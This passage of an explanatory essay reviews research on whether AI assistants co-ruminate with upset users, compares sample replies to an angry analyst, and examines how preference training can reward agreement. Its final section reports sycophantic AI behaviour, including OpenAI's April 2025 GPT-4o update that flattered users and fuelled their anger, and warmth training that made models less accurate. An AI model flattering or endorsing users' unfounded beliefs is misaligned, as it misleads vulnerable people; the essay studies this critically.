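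The students who texted Sam felt less bad but no less lonely, which resembles the first result from Hu and colleagues. The headline of UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) is slightly oversimplified, because the human pairs had met in person at the start and might have become less lonely simply from knowing somebody on campus, whatever they texted about. The students also weren't necessarily upset, and nobody asked them to vent.

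### A month of ChatGPT

OpenAI and researchers at MIT ran a larger trial, in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 981 participants. The researchers assigned them to nine groups, which differed in whether people used GPT-4o by text or with one of two kinds of voice, and in whether they discussed personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice.

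Loneliness fell very slightly over the month, and people spent slightly less time with others. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbot use caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, after accounting for how lonely they were at the start. They also socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers set only a daily minimum, and people chose how much longer to talk. Someone whose friends were away that month might have talked to ChatGPT for longer because she was lonely.

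The researchers did assign topics at random, which makes comparisons between the topic groups more informative. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (a coefficient of 0.03), but less dependent on the chatbot. One of the personal prompts asked people what they were most grateful for, so this group's task was rather different from venting. Only 43.1% of its conversations were mainly about emotional support.

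Fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the trial were included in the analysis, mostly because the others had missed surveys or daily tasks. People who found the conversations unpleasant may well have been among those who stopped taking part.

In a later analysis of the same 981 people, Shi and colleagues looked at whether participants would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI, a human or both.

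| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Their own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Talking about personal matters with ChatGPT for a month made people more willing to do so again and less inclined to talk to a human. People who talked about non-personal matters hardly changed, so familiarity with the chatbot alone doesn't explain the shift. Most people in every group still said they would choose a human, though, and participants were reporting what they would do rather than what they had done.

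The people whose preferences shifted most towards AI had also received more validation. When the share of ChatGPT's messages that validated feelings was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a person would choose AI at the end were 1.98 times as high. But the odds rose almost as much with how often people shared their problems (1.91), and people who share more problems presumably get more validation. We can't tell from these figures which of the two, if either, changed people's preferences.

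### Rumination after eight structured sessions

One small study measured rumination before and after people used an assistant. In *Large Language Model–Based Intervention for Emotion Regulation and Rumination Among University Students*, Fakouri, Khodabakhshi-Koolaee and colleagues (2026) gave 15 Iranian students eight weekly sessions with ChatGPT and compared them with 15 students who received no intervention. On a scale from 22 to 88, rumination fell from 50.73 to 35.80 in the ChatGPT group and from 58.67 to 57.80 in the comparison group. The researchers report that the improvement lasted for three months.

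The students followed a programme and weren't free to vent. They asked ChatGPT to help them challenge a negative thought, work through a problem step by step, or plan what to do when they caught themselves ruminating. If the result is right, an assistant can reduce rumination by guiding people through exercises like these, but the study provides little evidence about what happens when people vent.

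Several problems cast doubt on the size of the effect. The two groups started eight points apart, and the researchers describe the assignment as only partly random. The students who used ChatGPT also knew they were supposed to be getting better. The reported statistics imply that nearly everyone in that group improved by about the same amount, which is unusual when people start with such different scores. The researchers also report that psychology was the most common subject, but their table of the students' subjects doesn't include it.

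Larger trials suggest that benefits may not last. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials of AI support that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effect. Most of the trials followed people for eight weeks or less, so there was little long-term evidence.

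### Who comes back, and when

Experimenters usually decide what people talk about and for how long. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at what people do on their own, using 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the US, the UK and Canada. Everyone also filled in a questionnaire about symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks, and 195 scored at or above the threshold for moderate symptoms.

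| Share of conversations | Fewer symptoms | More symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Between 11 pm and 5 am | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| About mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| About problems with other people | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Showing sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% |

People with more symptoms also kept coming back to these subjects. Among people who had used ChatGPT in at least six different months, those with more symptoms had more months in which over 5% of their conversations were about mental health. The same was true of problems with other people and of loneliness.

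Co-rumination with ChatGPT would produce this pattern, but other explanations fit just as well. Depressed people often sleep badly and have more problems to discuss. Someone who asks about anxiety in March and a divorce in June has returned to the topic of mental health without discussing the same problem twice. Sehgal and colleagues counted topics, not repeated stories, and relied on a language model's labels, which they hadn't validated. They also measured symptoms only once, so they can't show whether using ChatGPT made anyone more depressed.

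ChatGPT was slightly more likely to agree uncritically with people who had more symptoms, but the difference didn't hold up once the researchers controlled for topic, model and other factors. It suggested professional help about equally often to both groups (16.0% and 16.9%), even though people with more symptoms were about twice as likely to be seeking support.

### An assistant compared with a friend

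Suppose the analyst starts eating lunch at her desk and talks to the assistant, instead of her colleague, about her manager. Whether she is co-ruminating with the assistant depends on the same conditions as before, and the assistant differs from her colleague on each of them.

| Condition | Should weaken the effect | Should strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | If it remembers earlier conversations, it can point out that she has told the story before | It doesn't tire of the story, and it is available at two in the morning |
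| Mutuality | It has no grievances of its own to add | Its questions can keep her talking |
| Negative focus | It usually offers another view as well | It may endorse her account, particularly when she vents |
| Lack of resolution | It can help her write the email straight away | It doesn't have to leave, and rarely changes the subject |

The biggest difference is that the colleague complains too. When she describes what the manager did to her in March, the analyst has a second offence to be angry about. The colleague may also be depressed, and Schwartz-Mette and Rose found that co-rumination helps to explain how depression spreads between friends. An assistant has no grievances of its own to share. For this reason alone, an hour of complaining to it should upset the analyst less than an hour of complaining with her colleague.

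But she would also lose much of what makes co-rumination worthwhile. The colleague's story shows the analyst that she isn't the only one, and telling it is an act of trust. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' study, friends felt better supported when both were dwelling on the problem, but not when only one was. The students who texted Sam felt less bad but no less lonely. So the analyst might get a milder form of the harm and very little of the friendship.

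An assistant with no grievance of its own can still keep the conversation going with questions, as a friend can. If it ends each reply with "What did the directors do then?", the analyst will probably replay the meeting. She may stop if it instead asks what she wants to say on Monday.

Availability is the strongest reason to expect more harm from an assistant than from a friend. Rimé's group suspected that people who still need to talk sometimes stop because their friends have heard enough. People talking to an assistant don't have that reason to stop. The assistant is also available at two in the morning, when the analyst is most likely to be ruminating and her colleague is asleep. But she would otherwise ruminate alone, so the conversation is worse for her only if it makes her ruminate longer.

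*A Conditional Companion* (2026) reports interviews with people with mental health disorders who used language models. Several turned to the models when their thoughts were going in circles, and asked for lists, breakdowns or step-by-step plans. One of them, who was worried about work, said that the model had asked whether they could talk to their manager. Another, who had recently given birth, used ChatGPT mostly to get her feelings out and wasn't looking for a solution. Only the first of these conversations was leading towards a decision.

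An assistant's effect on negative focus is also mixed. In Chi and colleagues' study, most replies included some reframing, which a sympathetic colleague might never offer. But replies to venting contained more endorsement than replies to requests for advice, and Cheng and colleagues found that people are more willing to return to a model that agrees with them. Someone who wants to hear that her manager is a thief might therefore come back more often, which would also increase repetition.

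Memory could help or harm, depending on how the assistant uses it. An assistant with no record of earlier conversations can't tell that this is the analyst's ninth message about the same meeting, and she has to tell the whole story again each time. One that remembers could ask how things went with the email she had planned to send. But it could also bring the complaint up again by opening with "Has he done it again?" when she only wants to fix a slide.

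Quan and colleagues tested a companion with a memory on 19 people over 14 days and 1,093 sessions. Over time, people wrote shorter messages and rated the conversations as more helpful. But the companion sometimes forgot people's corrections or repeated advice. A forgotten correction could matter a great deal to the analyst. If she tells the assistant on Tuesday that her manager had credited her after all, and on Friday it still treats him as someone who steals work, it is repeating an appraisal she has already given up.

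*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) makes the most explicit claim that chatbots co-ruminate, based on conversations between chatbots and simulated patients. The researchers read the transcripts in which a patient's condition became severely worse and identified co-rumination as the main cause. In one pattern, the chatbot took up a patient's metaphor and kept developing it until both were treating it as real. The simulations show that a chatbot can produce this kind of conversation, but they can't show how a person's mood would change, because a simulated patient follows a program.

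A proper test of whether co-ruminating with an assistant is linked to depression would have to last longer than the four-week OpenAI and MIT trial and include depression as a main outcome. Among friends, the average correlation between co-rumination and depressive symptoms is only about 0.13. If the link were equally strong for assistants, a study would need roughly 480 people to have a good chance of detecting it. That trial had twice that many, but its main outcomes were loneliness, socialising and dependence on the chatbot.

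## Which replies the evidence favours

For the analyst, the evidence favours a reply that briefly validates her anger, makes no assumptions about the manager's motives, and then asks a question she can answer with a fact or a plan. Researchers have tested some of these steps with assistants and others only with people, and the rest are inferences. Nobody has tested the whole sequence against the alternatives, but developers have to decide how assistants answer angry people before anyone does.

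This section compares invented replies at three points in her week: her first angry message, her fifth message in the same conversation, and her third return to the subject.

### The first message

The analyst has just sent the message in which she calls her manager a thief.

| Kind of reply | Sample |
|---|---|
| Only agrees | "He stole your work because he knew you'd stay quiet. He doesn't deserve you." |
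| Only soothes | "I'm so sorry. Four months is a long time, and of course this hurts." |
| Reframes at once | "Maybe he was nervous and forgot to mention you. It's almost a compliment that he chose your report." |
| Validates, then asks | "Four months of work, and you had to watch someone else present it. No wonder you're angry. Did he say anything about who wrote it?" |

Parlamis's experiments leave it unclear whether a third party's agreement makes anger worse, so the better objection to the agreeing reply is that it presents a guess about the manager's motives as fact.

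The soothing reply is kind and contains nothing false, but it probably won't change much. In a University of Manchester study, adding or removing validation made no difference to how helpful people found a supportive message. Batenburg and Das found that people felt slightly closer to a stranger who comforted them than to one who reframed their problem, but the difference was not statistically significant.

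A common argument against immediate reframing is that upset people resist a new view, and some evidence supports this. In *Sense or sensibility?* (2018), people rated possible responses to different emotional situations. They strongly disliked responses to anger and sadness that offered only a new perspective or other cognitive support, but were more open to such responses for worry and regret. Reframing also takes effort. In *Cognitive Costs of Reappraisal* (2016), Ortner, Ste Marie and Corno had people reappraise unpleasant pictures while doing a simple reaction task, and more intense pictures interfered more with the task.

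*The Dynamics of Interpersonal Emotion Regulation* (2025) found that people wanted both comfort and cognitive support more when their emotions were stronger. The researchers had predicted that they would want cognitive support less. The study put 208 people in pairs and had one person in each pair talk about an upsetting situation for eight minutes. The speakers then watched the recording in 20-second pieces, rating how strong their emotions had been and what support they had wanted.

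So upset people may dislike being offered a new view only when it comes without comfort. That is still a good reason to validate their feelings first, which takes only a sentence. Li and Shih found that anger fell slightly more when a chatbot validated feelings as well as reframing the event.

Conversations between strangers also suggest that reframing and accepting someone's emotions work well together. Jurkiewicz, McGarrigle and Oveis (2023), in *How to Improve Others’ Emotions*, had 121 pairs of students talk by video for six minutes about something stressful in one student's life. Students whose listener reframed more felt less negative (r = −0.22) and more positive (r = 0.24). A listener's acceptance of their emotions had no significant direct link with how they felt, but students whose listener accepted their emotions more tended to feel more understood and cared for, and students who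 felt this way tended to feel better. These are correlations, and the students weren't very upset to begin with, averaging 1.46 out of 5 for negative emotion.

In the sample reframing, the assistant also makes up an excuse for someone it knows almost nothing about, and validation wouldn't fix that. Asking what the manager said lets the analyst supply the facts. She might remember that he mentioned her, or she might become more certain that he didn't.

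Even the fourth reply could mislead her, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. If she asks whether he is a thief, the assistant should say what it can and can't judge: "If he gave you no credit, that was unfair. I can't tell why he did it." Researchers haven't tested whether people hear this as honest or as a lack of support.

### The fifth message

In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, conversations with an AI averaged about 12 exchanges. The analyst's fifth message could therefore come before the halfway point, when she may be as angry as she was at the start. Suppose she has told the assistant that the manager thanked "the team" and that her name wasn't on the slides. Now she writes, "Why do people always do this to me?"

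| Kind of reply | Sample |
|---|---|
| Only agrees | "Because people like him look for someone talented who won't fight back." |
| Only soothes | "That sounds exhausting. Anyone would feel worn down." |
| Reframes at once | "This could be a chance to become more assertive." |
| Validates, then asks | "It's horrible to feel that this might keep happening. What do you want the directors to know before the report goes any further?" |

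The agreeing reply is worse here than at the start, because it now accepts a judgment of her whole life and attributes it to a weakness in her character. The reframing has a similar fault, since it implies the meeting went badly because she wasn't assertive enough.

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues identified ten tactics that people and language models use to express empathy, including validating feelings and paraphrasing. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), they report that the models consistently follow a template that people like. A soothing reply is still kind, but an upset person may like it less after reading several like it.

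The last reply replaces a "why" question that has no clear answer with a practical one. Studies of concrete thinking give this some support, particularly when the thinking leads to a next step. The Manchester research on specific advice supports it too. *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, an earlier version of that work, reports that the experiment testing such advice had 188 participants.

The assistant could also question her belief that people always do this to her. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, tested a chatbot that did this, though with people who had been through a breakup. It first asked what had happened and how the person felt. It then looked for a limiting belief, such as "I'll never find love again", and went through the evidence for and against it. Next it asked "what if" questions, explored other explanations, and finally asked what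 the person now saw differently.

The researchers gave the model only the instructions for its current stage because they were concerned that a model told both to validate and to challenge people would mostly validate. A second call to the model checked the conversation's progress, and the chatbot couldn't move past the belief stage until it had found a belief to work on.

In one randomised trial, 254 adults either had a single chatbot session of about 20 minutes or only filled in questionnaires. From a starting average of about 36, distress had fallen a week later by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the comparison group (d = 0.70). After roughly five weeks, the falls were 9.8 and 7.3 (d = 0.26). The gap narrowed mostly because the comparison group kept improving, so the chatbot may mainly have sped up a recovery that was already happening.

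A third of the participants had dropped out by the one-week follow-up. The comparison group didn't talk to anyone, so we can't tell whether questioning beliefs helped or whether any attentive conversation would have worked as well. The breakups had also happened about 18 months earlier on average, whereas the analyst's meeting is recent. Still, this is some of the best evidence that an assistant can bring recovery as well as relief. It might ask the analyst, "Has anyone at work given you proper credit before?"

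Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, also left reframing until late in the conversation. Their chatbot asked each of 100 employees of a technology company 11 questions about a stressful situation. The first seven covered the situation and the person's thoughts, feelings and actions, and only the last four invited another view. The chatbot never suggested a reframing itself. Stress fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale, but the study had no comparison group.

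Both teams let people tell their story first, but neither tested a different order. Starting with the story is a sensible guess, since an assistant can't usefully question an account it hasn't heard.

If the analyst is too angry to answer a practical question, the assistant could suggest leaving the email until morning, or offer a few minutes of slow breathing. It could also give her some distance by asking what she would say to a friend who had described the same meeting. Experiments support both calming and distancing, although calming had only a small effect on people researchers had just provoked.

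### The third return in a week

On Thursday, the analyst writes about the meeting for the third time since Monday: "I still can't stop thinking about it. He's such a thief." Suppose the assistant can read the earlier conversations, including one in which she drafted an email to him.

| Kind of reply | Sample |
|---|---|
| Only agrees | "Of course you can't. He got away with it, and he knows it." |
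| Only soothes | "I'm sorry it still hurts. You can always come here and let it out." |
| Reframes at once | "A year from now, you'll hardly remember that meeting." |
| Validates, then asks | "It makes sense that this still stings. We talked about it on Monday and Tuesday too, and you'd drafted an email to him. What happened with that?" |

The soothing reply does little harm on Monday, but by Thursday it encourages her to keep doing something that hasn't helped. The agreeing reply is worse because it gives her a new reason to be angry without any new facts.

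The reframing may well be true, but it sounds like an instruction to stop complaining. Jurkiewicz and colleagues classed remarks such as "You'll get over it" as suppression, which means signalling that someone should hide their feelings. Students whose listeners used more suppression felt less understood and less cared for.

The last reply mentions the repetition as a fact and asks about the one thing that might have changed. No study here tested whether this helps, and it could easily embarrass her. "This is the third time you've brought this up" means much the same thing, but she might hear it as a complaint.

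An assistant should also be slow to decide that someone is ruminating. *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026) examined students' conversations with an AI wellbeing coach and found rumination in only 5 of 38 students and in fewer than 1% of messages. Suppose 1% of messages are ruminative, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 1,000 messages, it would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag about 50. Rumination is probably more common among people who come to vent, and three conversations about the same meeting are much better evidence of it than a single gloomy message. Even then, the assistant should ask what has changed since the earlier conversations before assuming that the person is ruminating.

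This is also a good time to bring in other people, for example by asking, "Did anyone at work see your earlier drafts?" A colleague who did could help establish the facts and keep her company. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, asked 17 young Americans to design AI support for emotional problems. Many of the participants' ideas involved preparing for a conversation with someone else. One participant had told an AI how a particular person usually reacted, so that it could help him choose his words and plan how to leave the conversation if necessary. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a user describes sorting out their thoughts with AI before taking them to a human therapist.

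Talking to other people may not calm her any faster. Rauers and Riediger (2022), in *Ease of mind or ties that bind*, followed 100 couples and found that telling a partner about daily hassles had both good and bad effects on mood, but predicted closeness. An assistant can't give her a closer relationship with a colleague, but it could hinder one. Some ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) said constant validation can make people feel justified in cutting others off.

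### The recommended sequence

The table lists the steps in a sensible order, though not every conversation needs all of them. "Tested with assistants" means researchers tried something close to the step with a language model, not that they proved it helps people recover.

| Step | Main reason | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the feeling briefly | People dislike a new view without comfort | Tested with assistants, but only alongside reframing; small benefit |
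| Leave motives and blame open when they are unclear | The assistant has heard one side, and agreement makes people surer of it | Inferred; the tests with assistants compared agreement with disapproval |
| Ask what happened | New facts can change an appraisal, while "why me?" has no clear answer | Inferred, mostly from studies of people thinking alone |
| Ask about or suggest a next step | Practical suggestions improve how people feel | Tested with assistants, using single messages |
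| Question a sweeping belief or offer another view | A changed appraisal can outlast the conversation | Tested with assistants; lasting benefit in one trial about breakups |
| Offer distance | People who step back tend to feel less upset | Tested only with people |
| Offer calming | Lower arousal may make it easier to think | Tested only with people, sometimes through a digital device |
| Mention repetition gently | Going over the same ground prolongs distress | Inferred |
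| Point to people who can help | They can check facts, act and offer closeness | Inferred, with some support from interviews |

For a single reply, the second and fourth steps matter most. An assistant that skips validation may seem cold, but if it invents a motive for the manager, the analyst may form a false belief and act on it at work.

### How well language models reframe

Models are fairly good at suggesting other views of a situation, which makes several of these steps less risky than they would otherwise be. In *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, Li, Herderich and colleagues compared OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 with people trained in reappraisal. Across four studies with 3,740 participants, GPT-4 did better, both with written scenarios and in live conversations where the upset person rated the result. Paying people for better reframings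 made them spend longer on the task but didn't close the gap. People rated reframings as less effective when they were labelled as AI, but still preferred GPT-4's to the human ones.

The Decoder reports that GPT-4 scored higher for effectiveness, empathy and novelty, but not for how closely its reframings fitted the situation. The analyst considers this fit very important, because a clever reinterpretation is useless if it ignores what happened.

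Li and Shih repeat an example from the instructions that Li and colleagues gave the model. In it, someone worries that a classmate who sneered at them is gossiping about them. The suggested reply says that we don't know what others are thinking and that the sneer might have been about something else, but that if the classmate did sneer at them, the classmate is unkind and not worth their time. The first part leaves the facts open, but the second still judges the classmate's character, and a model can easily learn to do this.

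Instructions seem to affect how well language models reframe a situation. *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided* (2024) tested models that had guidance based on psychological principles. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, clinical psychologists thought the models' reframings followed those principles better than human-written ones did. Li and Shih describe a large field study in which a reframing tool made negative emotions less intense for 68% of its users, though that figure alone can't show how many would have calmed down anyway.

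Most of this research measured the quality of a reframing or how people felt straight afterwards. It shows that models can produce another view and express it well, but it doesn't show that people recover. Researchers also don't always mean the same thing by reframing. The scheme Gueorguieva and colleagues used counts "Everything will be okay" as reappraisal, although it gives the analyst no new way to understand the meeting.

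### What people want, and "I only want to vent"

*Do people want empathy from AI?* describes studies in which people chose whether a human or an AI would respond to their troubles. Euro Security's *Comforting words from AI are often better received* (2026) reports that participants preferred humans but rated the AI's replies as more supportive. Part of AI's appeal is that people feel less judged. Across six studies with 3,341 people, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people were less afraid of being judged negatively after getting support from AI than from a human, and in three of the studies this reduced fear helped to explain better well-being. An assistant that seems to cross-examine an upset person could lose that advantage.

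Users also differ in how much warmth and agreement they want. The employees in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study valued questions that helped them organise their thoughts and find next steps, but had mixed reactions to empathy from a machine. Some ChatGPT users, including one who worked in mental health, defended its affirming style, while others complained that its feedback was meaningless if it would agree with anything.

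If the analyst begins by saying, "I only want to vent. No advice," an assistant that follows the recommended sequence too rigidly would ignore her request. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes a user who tells GPT-5 that he doesn't want a "huddle script" and gets a three-step list in the next reply anyway. The researchers picked 30 scenarios in which users signalled that they didn't want solutions, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. In those scenarios, GPT-5 held back advice less than the older GPT-4.1 did.

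The assistant should do as she asks and reply, "Okay, no advice. What happened?" An adult can reasonably choose relief over recovery, and turning every complaint into an exercise would be paternalistic. Anger often fades without help. She may also know things about herself that the assistant doesn't, for example that she always feels better after complaining for ten minutes and then sorts the problem out.

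But the assistant can listen, validate her anger and leave out advice without saying that the manager planned it, because asking to vent isn't the same as asking for agreement. Saying so would give her a false impression of how much the assistant knows, and she can't consent to that if she doesn't know it is happening. When she has finished, the assistant could ask once whether she wants to leave it there.

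If a user asks only to vent for the third time in a week, the assistant could mention the earlier conversations and offer the choice again. It should still follow the user's answer, unless the user seems to be in danger. But the assistant can also influence what the user prefers. Shi and colleagues found that a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT made people more willing to take personal problems to AI.

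### Anger that is justified

A harder objection is that people sometimes need their anger. If the manager really has taken credit for the analyst's work, an assistant that helps her calm down may make it easier for him to do it again. Ford and Troy (2019) review evidence for this worry. In economic games, people who used reappraisal to reduce their anger accepted more unfair offers. In another study, people who were good at reappraisal had worse psychological health if their stress was something they could control. The Association for Psychological Science's *Keeping Emotions in Check May Not Always Benefit Psychological Health* describes the same finding. The finding fits the analyst's situation because she can still do something about the report.

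The evidence is mixed. *The Hidden Cost of Control* studied students whose parents had divorced and concluded that reappraisal promoted action but preserved distress over time, which is almost the opposite of the usual concern. The studies used very different tasks, so we can't confidently predict from either result what the analyst would do.

This objection applies mainly to calming her down or explaining away the manager's behaviour. It applies much less to validating her anger and asking what she wants the directors to know, since that helps her act on it. In the University of Toronto's *Too upset to stay engaged?*, Ford mentions students who survived the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and wanted to stay angry so that they would keep campaigning on gun control. Ford adds that staying angry is a heavy burden, and that people might use reappraisal to get through the day without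 losing the anger that motivates them. An assistant could follow that advice by helping someone write to a politician and then asking whether they have eaten.

The sequence should also change in cases of discrimination. Suppose the analyst is the only Black woman on her team, and this is the third time the manager has presented a Black colleague's work as his own. "This always happens to us" may then be accurate and not a sign of rumination. Suggesting that he forgot would repeat what she has probably heard from people who didn't want to believe her. The assistant still can't know his motives, but it can say that three such incidents deserve serious attention and help her write down dates, witnesses and what each person contributed.

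Ford and Troy describe a study in which Latino people who used reappraisal more tended to have more depressive symptoms if they experienced a lot of racial oppression, and fewer if they didn't. People who are already depressed may reappraise more because they have more to cope with, so the finding is only a reason for caution. *Discrimination Against Healthcare Workers by Patients and Colleagues* also makes a moral argument, using the term "affective injustice" in discussing the pressure on people to manage emotions that others devalue. If a nurse learns to turn her attention away from a patient's racist remarks, she may feel better that afternoon, but the patient will probably go on making them.

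### Abuse and grief

When someone describes abuse, the assistant should say that the abuse was wrong. It might tell the woman whose partner hit her, "He was wrong to hit you, and nothing you said makes that your fault. Are you safe right now?" It should then help her reach a domestic violence service or someone she trusts, using a device her partner can't check. Asking her to see the event from his point of view could be dangerous. Ford and Troy cite evidence that people who play down a partner's aggression may be more likely to stay in an abusive relationship.

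Grief is different because there may be no false belief to question and no problem to solve. If a man writes that his father died on Sunday, he is likely to hate a reframing such as "At least he had a long life." Participants in *Sense or sensibility?* disliked purely cognitive support for sadness as well as for anger, although imagining a sad situation is much milder than losing a parent. The assistant could say that it is sorry and ask whether he would like to talk about his father. If he tells the same story three times in a week, the assistant doesn't have a good enough reason to mention the repetition, since he may be telling it simply to remember his father. He may still welcome practical help if he has a funeral to arrange.

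If he blames himself for missing a phone call that night, gently asking what he knew at the time might help. Menzel and colleagues' chatbot did something similar with beliefs about breakups, but the comparison is weak because their participants weren't recently bereaved.

### Culture and clumsy reframing

Much of the evidence comes from North America and Western Europe, and the recommended replies reflect some assumptions common there. An assistant that asks an employee "What do you want to say to him?" about her manager assumes that she can challenge him without losing her job or embarrassing her family. Style preferences can vary too. PsyPost's *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use* notes that an emoji can make a casual message friendlier but professional advice less credible. An assistant shouldn't guess someone's preferences from their nationality. It can ask what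 would be possible where they work, and accept that the best next step may be to speak to an uncle or say nothing until their contract is renewed.

Clumsy reframing is the most practical risk. Ford and Troy report that in laboratory studies, between a third and a half of people felt worse when they tried to reappraise than when they responded naturally. Those people were trying to change their own thinking. A model may supply better ideas, but someone else's reinterpretation can also feel insulting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' chatbot asked whether the trigger justified the intensity of the person's thoughts and feelings. That question is normal in therapy, but to the analyst it might sound like "Why would that make you so angry?", the kind of comment researchers have used to invalidate people on purpose.

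It is safer to offer one possibility as a question, so that she can reject it. If she answers, "No, he didn't forget. I reminded him that morning," the assistant should accept the correction and help her with the email, without looking for another excuse for him.

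## How training could reward those replies

An assistant will learn to validate the analyst's anger without assuming the manager's motives only if training rewards that reply more than one that calls the manager a thief. Which reply gets the higher reward depends on who scores the replies, when they do so and what they look for.

### From choices to rewards

The reward model predicts raters' choices by giving each reply a number, r. For two replies, A and B, the usual formula is:

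P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the two replies' rewards. If the rewards are equal, it is 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its rewards make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

The rewards can reflect only what raters knew when they chose. If the analyst gives a reply a thumbs-up at midnight because she feels better, the thumbs-up stays in the data no matter how she feels on Monday. Ratings at the end of a chat therefore don't show whether the person recovers. Zech and Rimé's volunteers found talking useful but recovered no faster, and they would have given such a system many good ratings.

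### What ordinary raters miss

Chi and colleagues tested whether people without clinical training notice endorsement. They showed each of 94 American adults one Reddit post and three replies to it. The model had written one reply as a friend, one as a therapist and one with no role. The adults marked which of the nine soothing, reframing and endorsing behaviours each reply contained, and rated how helpful and desirable it was from 0 to 4. About three people rated each reply, and the researchers used the majority judgment.

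| | Present according to both trained raters, and caught | Absent according to both trained raters, and correctly left unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 59% |
| Reframe | 67% | 80% |
| Endorse | 60% | 86% |

The 60% for endorsement comes from 18 of 30 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. But these people had a description of endorsement and were looking for it, which raters in ordinary preference training usually aren't. The 30 cases were also probably among the more obvious, since both trained raters had spotted them.

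Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between roles. Friend replies averaged 2.87, therapist replies 2.78 and replies with no role 2.73. In the researchers' statistical model, the gap between friend and therapist was 0.10 (90% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.27). People could still tell the roles apart somewhat, guessing correctly 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

If one point of helpfulness equalled one unit of reward in training, a gap of 0.10 would give the friend's reply a 52.5% chance of winning (interval 48.0% to 56.7%). This conversion is only an illustration, because the two scales have no fixed relation. Ratings like these barely penalise the friend's extra endorsement and, if anything, slightly reward it.

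Even a gap this small can matter, though raters could hardly choose between the replies. Developers usually penalise the assistant for moving too far from the model they started with. In the standard version, ideal training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a gap of 0.10 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. An assistant that started out writing both kinds of reply equally often would then write the friend's kind 73% of the time.

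### When ratings favour agreement

If raters only fail to notice endorsement, their ratings don't penalize it, so it may rise or fall with whatever else changes in training. If they like it, training increases it. Chi and colleagues' results mostly show that raters fail to notice endorsement, but there is other evidence that they like it.

Thrive Global's *The High Cost of AI Flattery* quotes an Anthropic study in which people and reward models preferred convincing sycophantic answers to correct ones "a non-negligible fraction of the time", which could still be a minority of the time. Cheng and colleagues' participants also rated agreeing replies above disapproving ones, but those replies were about the participants' own real or imagined conflicts, whereas Chi and colleagues' raters were reading about a stranger. Users may therefore favour agreement more than paid raters do, which is a reason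 to be especially careful with thumbs-up data.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

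OpenAI's checks before the launch had a similar weakness to the new reward. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, so the company went ahead. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after the rollout finished. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

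The episode shows that a developer can release a more sycophantic model while user ratings look fine. It's unclear how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and called its explanation an early assessment.

Training can also make a model agree with users more without using any ratings. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 messages and replies from real conversations with language models and had each reply rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then tested them on questions about general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories. On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. When the question included a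 false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points.

In the same analysis, the gap between warm and original models was 6.8 points for plain questions and 11.9 when users said they were sad. Anger made no significant difference, so the analyst might be at less risk than someone who is grieving. The researchers also trained two of the models to be cold, and those did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process itself didn't cause the gap.

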